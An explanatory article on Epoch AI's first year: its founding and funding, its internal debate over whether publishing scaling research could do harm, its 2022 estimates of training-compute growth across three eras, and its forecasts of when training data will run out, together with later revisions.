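# Epoch's founding year, 2022: compute trends, data limits and hardware

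## How Epoch was founded and funded

Epoch, now called Epoch AI, is a nonprofit research group that collects data about machine learning and uses it to forecast how artificial intelligence will develop. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns a task by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit examples, a process known as training. Seven people founded the group in April 2022. In its first year, it estimated how much computation developers use to train AI models, how much text and imagery exists to train them on, and how much computing power a dollar buys.

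In *Announcing Epoch*, Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) said their mission was to find out when and how transformative AI will arrive. By this they meant AI systems that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did, a definition based on effects rather than on intelligence or the ability to do a particular task. They promised models of "when and how fast" such AI would come, and Epoch AI's website pointed readers to an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on why the speed of the transition matters for AI alignment. The founders expected grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers to use the answers. For example, a funder who expects transformative AI in ten years has reason to back different projects from one who expects it in sixty.

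### Why inputs, and in what units

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said in an interview on episode 37 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2024) that nobody can measure transformative AI before it exists, and that even the abilities of present systems are hard to measure. Image generators had clearly progressed in four years, from vague blobs to photorealism, but it is hard to say by how much. Inputs are easier to count. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) named compute, data and better algorithms as the three drivers of the field, and chose to study compute because it was the "most readily quantified factor". Earlier research had also tied the scale of models to their abilities, and compute had grown at a remarkably regular rate.

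The choice has a drawback, because inputs alone don't give a date for transformative AI. A forecaster must also assume how much input a given ability requires. Two years after the founding, Sevilla told Filan that no one had a really good answer to what a model far larger than any that existed then could do.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The count here covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments or the computing done when people use the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, so a chip that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

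Researchers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because the numbers span such a wide range. The trend lines in the 2022 compute paper rise roughly nineteen OOMs, from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to around 10^24.

Growth rates usually appear as doubling times: how long a quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. With a doubling time of T months, a year holds 12/T doublings, so the quantity multiplies each year by

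2^(12/T).

A doubling time of T months equals growth of 12/T times the base-10 logarithm of 2, or about 3.6/T, orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. Doubling every six months is therefore growth of four times a year, or 0.6 OOM, while doubling every two years is about 1.4 times a year, or 0.15 OOM. Growth of 0.5 OOM per year is about 3.2 times a year, with a doubling time of a little over seven months.

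OOMs also make growth rates comparable. When Sevilla said that training compute was growing fourfold a year and hardware efficiency by 35 percent a year, Filan divided 4 by 0.35 and got about twelve. In OOMs, the rates are roughly 0.6 and 0.12 on Sevilla's figures, a ratio of five. The second comparison is the useful one because OOMs can be added. If training compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year and compute per dollar by 0.12, then bigger budgets, longer training runs and other factors must account for the remaining 0.48.

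### From a spreadsheet to an organisation

Sevilla studied mathematics and computer engineering in Madrid and began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. According to the TIME profile *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024), pandemic restrictions kept him at home with time to think about where the field was going, and he was surprised to find no systematic analysis of its recent trends. The main precedent was *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI post that based its trend on 15 systems. Sevilla started going through papers in his spare time with Pablo Villalobos, who as a schoolboy had heard him give a talk on rationality and AI.

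In the summer of 2021 Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published their first dataset, in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. It covered 139 systems built between 1952 and 2021, and it gave parameter counts but not training compute. A parameter count is a rough proxy for a model's complexity, and can usually be worked out from a description of the model's architecture. They acknowledged that they had picked systems partly by citations, awards and historical importance and partly because they found them interesting, and that academic papers in English were over-represented. They also thought mistakes were likely, and offered readers $5 for each one they found. They said training compute and dataset size were arguably better indicators than parameter counts, and that they wanted to add both. On 1 July Sevilla (2021) posted a link to the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, the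 discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

More volunteers joined, and Sevilla put his doctorate on hold. In an early call for helpers, the group asked for one hour a week of curating entries. The group's suggested citation for its dataset lists nine people, three of whom (Cerón, Matthew Burtell and Amogh Nanjajjar) did not become founders of Epoch.

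The compute paper followed in February 2022. Its six authors listed six different affiliations, as Epoch did not yet exist. They compiled training compute estimates for 123 notable systems and found that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. The Economist, the OECD and the website Our World in Data featured the work. Epoch writes in *Making sense of AI* that the paper's success led the group to found the organisation.

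Epoch was founded at a retreat in April 2022, where, Henshall reports, the members decided to form an organisation and picked its name with the help of a Twitter poll. They announced it publicly on Epoch's website on 23 June and on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 June. In July the same six authors published *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), now with Epoch as their shared affiliation, though four of them still listed a university or institute as well.

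The roles below come from the announcement on Epoch's website. Epoch has updated the biographies there since 2022, so some titles may date from after the founding.

| Founder | Role at Epoch | Affiliation in February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Director | University of Aberdeen |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| Lennart Heim | Strategy specialist | Centre for the Governance of AI |
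| Pablo Villalobos | Staff researcher | Complutense University of Madrid |
| Anson Ho | Staff researcher | University of St Andrews |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Research fellow | University of Tübingen |
| Edu Roldán | Senior software engineer | Not an author of the compute paper |

The group's outside advisers were Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and Neil Thompson of MIT, who had studied deep learning's growing need for computing power. The founders at first listed MIT itself among their close collaborators, but removed the mention because they didn't have permission to imply a partnership.

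Epoch planned two lines of research. The first was trend analysis, which meant gathering data on the past two decades of machine learning, explaining it and extrapolating from it. The second was quantitative forecasting, which would use techniques from economics and statistics to predict when and how fast advanced AI would come. The two were meant to help each other. Trend analysis provides values that forecasting models need, such as the growth rate of compute, and building the models shows which trends are worth measuring. By June 2022 the trend work was well ahead. In forecasting, Epoch had so far published two articles by Ho, both analyzing models that other people had built.

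### What Rethink Priorities did

Epoch began without a legal entity of its own. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded in 2018 with close ties to effective altruism, acted as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that receives money and handles administration for a project without its own legal entity. Rethink Priorities says it charges a fee for this service, and that founders keep their autonomy and decision-making power while it provides operational support, oversees the project's finances and extends its tax-exempt status to the project. The support could include help with budgets, accounting, contracts, hiring rounds and a website. In a testimonial on the sponsor's *Special Projects* page, Sevilla wrote that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring without this help, which had saved hundreds of hours of work.

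Rethink Priorities sponsored Epoch but did not incubate it, at least in the organisation's own sense of the word. When Rethink Priorities (2022) announced its Special Projects programme that September, it used "incubated" for internal projects that its own staff help to launch, and "fiscally sponsored" for projects that outsiders run. It named five projects that it was incubating, and wrote separately that it had "helped to launch" Epoch and continued to sponsor it. The looser use of "incubated" probably came later. In a call for new projects for 2025, Rethink Priorities wrote that it had "sponsored or incubated" seven projects in 2024, and gave Epoch as an example without specifying which term applied.

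Epoch left its sponsor in early 2025 and became an independent American charity, as Epoch AI (2026) reported in its review of that year.

### Money

Nearly all of Epoch's first funding came from Open Philanthropy. Its grant page, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, lists $1,960,000 awarded in June 2022 under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Epoch now lists the grant under that name. Open Philanthropy had also funded Sevilla personally before Epoch was founded, as he acknowledged in the compute paper. Besides funding Epoch, it supplied one of Epoch's two advisers and had staff who used Epoch's results.

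This money was to last until September 2023. In its *2022 impact report*, posted in February 2023, Epoch asked for $6.07 million for the two years after that, about $2.64 million for the first and $3.42 million for the second. The first grant worked out to roughly $1.5 million a year over some sixteen months, so Epoch was planning to grow quickly. At the time of the report, it had 13 staff, equivalent to 9 full-time employees.

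In April 2023 Open Philanthropy followed up with $6,922,565 for general support, more than the whole sum that Epoch had asked for.

### Could publishing do harm?

Many readers of the forum announcement feared that AI was advancing too fast to be made safe. They had reason to worry about research showing that bigger models perform better, since it might persuade someone to build bigger models. Two days after the announcement, a commenter named ofer raised this concern with the founders and asked how they decided what to analyse and how to present it. Ofer wrote that informing people about transformative AI could be very valuable but that getting them excited about scaling could be counterproductive, and noted that The Economist had shown Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale". Ofer did not claim that the article had done net harm.

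Sevilla answered twice. In his first reply, he said that any member of staff could object when a colleague announced a plan to publish. The staff would then discuss it and hold the work back if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit. If they could not agree, they would consult trusted partners. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately with selected readers.

His second reply was that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such matters in public. He argued that large companies already had huge incentives to scale up, so Epoch's public discussion was unlikely to influence them much, while people worried about safety would benefit from seeing the best current estimates. He added that Epoch still had to consider how its work could cause harm.

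Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often the procedure had changed anything. Sevilla recalled three in-depth discussions, none of which had led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three occasions when the group had dropped a project or edited information out of an article, for instance to avoid drawing attention to a topic. By this account, the group held back mainly through its own earlier decisions, which outsiders cannot check. Sevilla downvoted the follow-up question because an organisation asked about its secret projects might have to lie, then decided he was overthinking it and withdrew the vote.

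Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI companies learn anything new from Epoch. In 2024 Sevilla told Filan that Epoch's work probably helps people build better AI to some extent, but that companies already know much of it internally. Later in the conversation he agreed, again to some extent, that Epoch might understand the trends better than the companies do, because it looks at the overall picture while they focus on details. Both can be true of different pieces of work, but the more Epoch understands that the companies don't, the less reassuring his first point is.

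Epoch's public position has since shifted. In 2022, Sevilla described a rule for weighing the likely harm of a publication. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), he wrote that the organisation was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and would take on projects that speed it up or slow it down as long as their main purpose was public understanding. He also wrote that the staff were split on the question, and the founders' later careers support this. Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Besiroglu left to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating human work.

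## Training compute in three eras, and its use in AI governance

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* covers 123 systems, which Sevilla and colleagues called milestone models. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability criterion: over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important advance, or use in a notable setting. These criteria are hard to apply to new work, since a paper from 2021, for example, had had little time to collect 1,000 citations, so the team used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onward. They left out five systems that had used far less compute than others of their time, often from novel areas such as poker or hide-and-seek.

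### Estimating what developers don't report

Many papers omit the amount of compute used in training. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla described the "detective work" of finding out which cluster trained a model, with which chips and for how long. The 2022 team used two methods from *AI and Compute*, the 2018 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez.

One method is to count the operations. A language model reads text in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. To process one token, it performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. This is the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction. In training, a backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations. That makes six per parameter per token:

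training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token counts again each time the model goes through the data. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens in training. So its training compute was about

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10^23 in its database.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed, and utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. Its example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14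 FLOP/s and 30 percent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch had to assume both the utilisation and the number format, which determines the peak speed. Because of such assumptions, it prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

The 2022 team applied both methods to a few papers and got answers that differed by up to a factor of about two, so they expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within about that factor. Epoch is now more cautious and labels an estimate "Confident" if it is probably within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. The estimate for GPT-4 is "Speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. For some closed models, Epoch lacks even secondhand reports, so it fits a curve relating compute to benchmark scores for models whose compute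 it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the unknown compute.

### What the lines show

The team plotted the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines. The slope of each line gives a growth rate.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5 times |
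| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3 times |

Growth before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sevilla and colleagues date the deep learning era from 2010, because by then researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips (GPUs) and getting competitive results. Many histories date it from 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet won a major competition. The choice of date barely changes the doubling time.

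The middle row of the table probably mixes up two of the paper's analyses. The paper lists its end point as 2 × 10^18 FLOP, but growth at the stated rate from the stated start would reach about 10^22 by 2022. Another table in the paper gives an end point of 2 × 10^22, along with 77 models, a doubling time of 5.6 months and a much narrower interval of 5.1 to 6.2. The row's low end point and wide interval look a lot like the paper's separate fit for 2010 to 2016. The central estimate of the doubling time is about the same in all three.

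The team calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, which tests how much a result depends on which models happened to be in the sample. They drew 1,000 random samples from their dataset, so that some models appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. In each sample, they multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to represent estimation error, then fitted the line again. The interval contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

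The random factor has little effect, since a factor of two is only 0.3 OOM and the trend since 2010 rises by about seven. Independent errors also mostly cancel out. The bootstrap can't detect errors in the same direction, but even a tenfold drift in the estimates between 2010 and 2022 would put the growth rate off by less than 0.1 OOM a year, out of about 0.6.

The choice of models is a bigger worry, because compute varies widely between models of the same age. In Epoch's current list of notable models, those from 2018 range from about 10^15 to nearly 10^22 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues expected that a larger dataset would include more small experiments and show slightly faster recent growth. Epoch's later regression on 428 notable models published since 2010 roughly matches that expectation, giving growth of 4.7 times a year (its headline figure is 4.4), against 4.3 in the 2022 paper. The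 newer data also run to 2025, so the larger sample may not fully explain the difference.

### Why earlier estimates disagreed

Amodei and Hernandez had found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to their data and argued that growth had since stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3 used the most compute of any model in 2020, but only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in 2017.

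Extrapolation makes these differences huge. Over four years, compute grows about 18,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months and about 340-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months. In early 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used the 3.4-month figure to project training costs and concluded that the growth was unsustainable.

Sevilla and colleagues reproduced the fast growth when they restricted their data to September 2012 through December 2017, getting a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models. The two teams' estimates were therefore compatible, and the question was what happened after 2017. One possibility is that a single trend slowed down. The other is that a new group of very large models split off from the rest in late 2015, and Amodei and Hernandez had fitted one line through both groups.

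The team favoured the split because they thought it fitted developments after 2017 better. They also thought companies had begun to spend far more on some models than the old trend would have predicted. But the rough costs they cite fell from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $12 million for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. That pattern looks more like a few extravagant projects than the start of a new trend.

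### Was there a third era?

The team first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a rule that would select them. The rule uses a Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a model's log compute lies above or below the average for models of about the same date. Models from 2016 onward with a score of at least 0.76 counted as large-scale.

A rule like this will label some models "large-scale" whether or not they form a separate group. In an ordinary bell curve, about 22 percent of points lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, and the team's cutoff selected 20 of 83 models, or 24 percent. A gap between the large models and the rest would be better evidence, but the team listed 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side. Lower cutoffs gave doubling times of 10.7 and 11.6 months, so the growth rate isn't very sensitive to the choice of cutoff.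 That doesn't show that the large models are a separate group, and the team wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction".

They also gave inconsistent figures for how far the large models stood above the trend, 10 to 100 times in the abstract and 100 to 1,000 times in the conclusion. This may be because the gap between their fitted lines for large-scale and regular models shrinks from about 1,300 times in 2016 to about 30 times by early 2022. If both lines continued, they would meet in 2027, after which regular models would use more compute than large-scale ones. That is impossible by definition, so at least one of the growth rates had to change.

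In an appendix, the team warned against fitting trends to record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than any before them, because outliers are likely to dominate the result. In their example, the doubling time for record-setters after 2015 is 8.5 months in their table (a year in their text), with an interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months, when the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. Without those two, it is 7.5 months, and the line fits much better. However, the team acknowledged that record-setting models are also the ones most likely to advance the field.

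Epoch's database now lists AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. By that figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, rather than 1.5 times as much, and the stall that Lyzhov found disappears. The older estimates may have included compute for the simulated games that generated the system's training data, though this is a guess.

The jump in late 2015 also looks smaller in the current database. AlphaGo Fan, which opened the supposed third era in October 2015, is listed at 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. A language model called SNM-skip had reached 3.0 × 10^20 ten months earlier, and Google's translation system GNMT reached 6.6 × 10^21 in September 2016. From SNM-skip to GNMT, compute grew at about 5.5 times a year. That is close to the long-run growth rate Epoch later found for the largest models, though this is only a rough check on three hand-picked models.

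### Growth since 2022

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, allows a more direct test of these trends. The large-scale line ends at 8 × 10^23 FLOP in February 2022. Extending it 41 months to July 2025 gives about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at its own doubling time of 9.9 months, or about 1.2 × 10^26 at the regular-scale doubling time of 5.7 months. Epoch estimates Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 36 times the slower projection and 4 times the faster one.

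Grok 4 is a record-setter, so the team's warning applies to it. Less extreme models fall between the two projections. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the projections for that month are 1.0 × 10^25 at the slower rate and 6.4 × 10^25 at the faster one. Overall, the faster rate was more accurate, and projections based on the 9.9-month figure were far too low for the largest models.

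When Epoch AI updated the analysis in 2024, it had three times as many compute estimates. Training compute for notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, very close to the 2022 result. To identify the largest models, Epoch dropped the Z-score and took every model that ranked in the top ten by compute when it came out. Compute for these frontier models had grown by a factor of 5.3 a year since 2010. Epoch found that this growth slowed around 2018 to a factor of about 4.2 a year, so the slowdown that the 2022 team saw among large models was partly real, but much milder than they had estimated. If Epoch included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the recent rate fell to 3.3.

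Epoch's tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small for the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Language models later went through a similar catch-up. Their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, but growth for the largest models slowed to about 5-fold a year after mid-2020, around the time of GPT-3.

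Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, also gives a growth rate of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval is 4 to 6 times a year, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Most of the growth has come from higher spending, and some from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, and on current trends frontier models will reach that limit around 2027. Growth could then slow, unless developers compensate by using more chips.

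It has also become harder to say what training compute measures. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model on many tasks by putting more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, but Epoch has always counted only the final run. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's training should count towards the smaller one's total. The trend in final training runs was a decent guide in 2022 to how much computing went into the best models, but it is a weaker guide now.

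### Who used the figures

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the growth of training compute made hardware, and the engineers who can use it, strategically important, which helps explain why people working on policy took an interest. Besides the coverage by Our World in Data and by The Economist in June 2022, the work reached the OECD's expert group on AI compute. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) drew on it in evidence to a British government review of the country's computing needs. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI also endorsed Epoch.

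Some of these users were close to the project. Lennart Heim, one of the paper's authors, worked at GovAI, and Anderljung appears in the acknowledgements. Epoch gathered the endorsements for fundraising, so they were bound to be positive. They are decent evidence that people in AI governance found the numbers useful, but none of them identifies a decision that would have gone differently without the numbers.

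The database Epoch created for the 2022 paper has probably mattered more than the paper's three eras. Epoch has kept adding to it, and by 24 November 2026 it covered more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch says that the British government and the Stanford AI Index, an annual report on the field, cite its research.

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act. This use of the data came later, and doesn't mean that the 2022 paper influenced the EU's choice of threshold. Classifying individual models also requires more precise estimates than measuring a trend. The list includes Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate that Epoch derived from benchmark scores and marks as low-precision. If the true figure were half that, the model would fall below the legal threshold, though an error of that size would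 hardly affect a trend that spans many orders of magnitude.

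## The stock of training data and when it might run out

More computing power is of little use without enough data to train on. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text and how many images exist, and when AI developers would use them up. Six of Epoch's seven founders wrote the paper. They posted it in October 2022 and replaced it in 2024 with a rewrite whose numbers are very different.

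The argument that training data might run out has three steps. A model's performance depends on how much data it learns from. Training datasets are growing much faster than the data stock, the total amount of text or images that exists and could be used for training. If both trends continue, datasets will become as large as the stock, and estimates of both can be used to calculate when.

### Why bigger models need more text

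The first step rests on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each. One of their methods was to fit a formula of the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and the other letters are constants. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term and adding data shrinks only the last one. A developer who runs out of data can therefore keep improving a model by making it larger, but only up to a point.

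Compute-optimal training means choosing N and D to get the best performance from a fixed amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute C is about 6ND, so setting N to D/20 gives

D ≈ 1.8 × √C.

The optimal amount of data thus doubles when compute quadruples. By this rule GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, should have had about a trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Other teams have since replicated the finding that size and data should grow together, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though one of them found that the optimal number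 of tokens per parameter is lower with better data.

In the 2022 essay *chinchilla's wild implications*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that data would soon become a bottleneck for language models. *Will we run out of ML data?*, Epoch's summary of its paper by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), starts from that essay. Epoch added estimates of how much data exists and when it might run out.

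### Estimating demand and supply

Epoch projected demand for training data in two ways, one of which was to extend the historical trend. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Will We Have Enough Data?* that the largest high-quality text datasets grew from about 10^5 words in 1992 to 10^12 in 2022. That is 0.23 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or a doubling every 15.8 months. Image datasets grew about half as fast, at 0.11 OOM a year.

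Villalobos and colleagues thought this trend was likely to mislead, because an abnormally large increase in compute had supported it. They therefore based their other projection on a forecast of how much compute developers would have, and used the square-root rule to calculate how much data developers would want.

Supply was harder to estimate. For low-quality text, which includes almost anything people write online, Villalobos and colleagues built five models:

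- Recorded speech: each person produces 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, of which digital devices capture between 0.5 and 50 percent.
- Internet users: each writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year.
- Popular platforms: YouTube, Twitter and blogs make up 5 to 40 percent of the internet, which implies 8.9 to 110 trillion new words a year.
- Indexed websites: tens of billions of them, with 500 to 50,000 words each.
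- Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: it gains 8 to 44 trillion words a year.

Many of these inputs are guesses that span a factor of ten or more. Using several models protects against a mistake in any one of them, but not against a shared tendency to guess high or low. The combined stock came to roughly 10^14 to 10^15 words.

For high-quality text, the team added up books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion words), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and computer code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion). Sources like these made up 30 to 50 percent of the text in the datasets developers were using, so the team divided the sum by that share to estimate the total. The result was 9 × 10^12 words, with an interval from 4.6 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^13. A rough check using the geometric mean of each range gives about 7.5 × 10^12. The division at least doubles the sum, and it assumes that the supply of books, papers and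 code limits how much web text developers can use.

### The exhaustion dates

The table gives the median year in which datasets reach the size of each stock, with 90 percent intervals. The decimals are fractions of a year, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024.

| Stock | Historical trend | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
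| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032.0 to 2049.8) |

The paper's best-known date, for when high-quality data runs out, looks about a year too early on the paper's own inputs. The largest dataset in October 2022 had about 2 × 10^12 words. Reaching 9 × 10^12 takes 2.2 doublings, or about 34 months at 15.8 months each, which leads to August 2025. That is about a year later than the paper's median but still inside its interval. The stock was also growing by 4 or 5 percent a year, which adds roughly three months and pushes the date slightly past the end of the interval.

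Elsewhere in the paper, an interval for images does not contain its own median, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. The team had spent less time on images and advised readers to treat its estimates of the image stock as lower bounds.

### Why 2024 became 2028

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues revised the forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), estimating the usable stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 2022 figure of 9 × 10^12 words is about 11 trillion tokens, so the estimate grew about 27-fold in two years.

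Two findings from 2023 account for most of the change. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections. Web text therefore no longer had to come in a fixed proportion to books and papers, which raised the estimate by a factor of about 5. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by a further factor of 2 to 5.

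Epoch also changed its counting method in the 2024 version of the paper, which starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is over 400 trillion tokens. The published median, which comes from a simulation, is 510 trillion. Epoch then assumed that 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, and scaled the result up to allow for training on the same text more than once.

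At the old dataset growth rate of 0.23 OOM a year, the 27-fold increase in the estimated stock would have delayed the median date for running out of data by about six years. But Epoch had also raised its estimate of dataset growth to 0.38 OOM a year, based on around 80 language models. At that rate the delay is a little under four years, which moves the median from mid-2024 to 2028. The new 80 percent interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

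The 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training. Developers often "overtrain", giving a smaller model more data than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B by a factor of about 10, by Epoch's measure. Developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100.

### Could something else replace the missing text?

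Epoch expected developers to adapt to a shortage of data. In November 2022 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that all their conclusions relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that the trends would continue and that nobody would make a major advance in data efficiency. They pointed to early progress such as EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from little data. Unlabelled data had never been scarce, so researchers had had little reason to economise on it, and there were probably easy gains left. A poll of some of Epoch's staff gave a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

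Other kinds of data look plentiful but would not delay a shortage for long. The 2024 version estimates that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the indexed web's 510 trillion gives about four times as much data as the web text alone. Datasets growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year grow fourfold in about a year and a half. The team thought private messages and closed social media would also delay a bottleneck by about a year and a half, if developers could overcome the legal and privacy problems. Estimates for video vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, but even the top of that range adds only a few years.

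Steady improvement in data efficiency is a stronger answer because it keeps pace with growing demand. Epoch estimated that better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, almost exactly as fast as datasets were growing. But nobody knew how much of that reduction came from using less data, so the match may be a coincidence.

Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write, could also grow with demand. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably helped only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Creative writing and strategic planning are harder to check, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of model collapse, in which errors build up as each generation of models trains on the output of the last.

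### Running out of text and running out of progress

Models can still improve after developers use up the stock. In the scaling formula, with D fixed, a bigger N lowers the loss until the middle term is close to zero. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains levelled off. They expected progress beyond 2030 to need new techniques, and they expected developers to find them because a data shortage would give companies a reason to spend far more on the problem.

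Some press coverage did not separate the forecast of a data shortage from the idea that AI progress would slow. New Scientist's *AI chatbots could hit a ceiling after 2026 as training data runs dry* (2023) opened by warning that high-quality text could run out within three years, "stalling AI progress". The Atlantic's *What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?* reported Epoch's prediction that programs like ChatGPT would run out of good reading material by 2027, and added that without new text AI's "hot streak" could end early. By contrast, DeepLearning.AI's account noted the large margins of error and listed developments that could prove the forecast wrong.

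Epoch bears some responsibility for the confusion. It wrote in the 2022 paper that data would become the main bottleneck if the paper's assumptions held, and that AI progress might slow as a result. A journalist who read only the conclusion would have found a date for high-quality text and a warning about a slowdown, but not the 20 percent estimate, which was in the last line of the blog post. That estimate covered the period up to 2040, so it was a much weaker claim than the headlines suggested.

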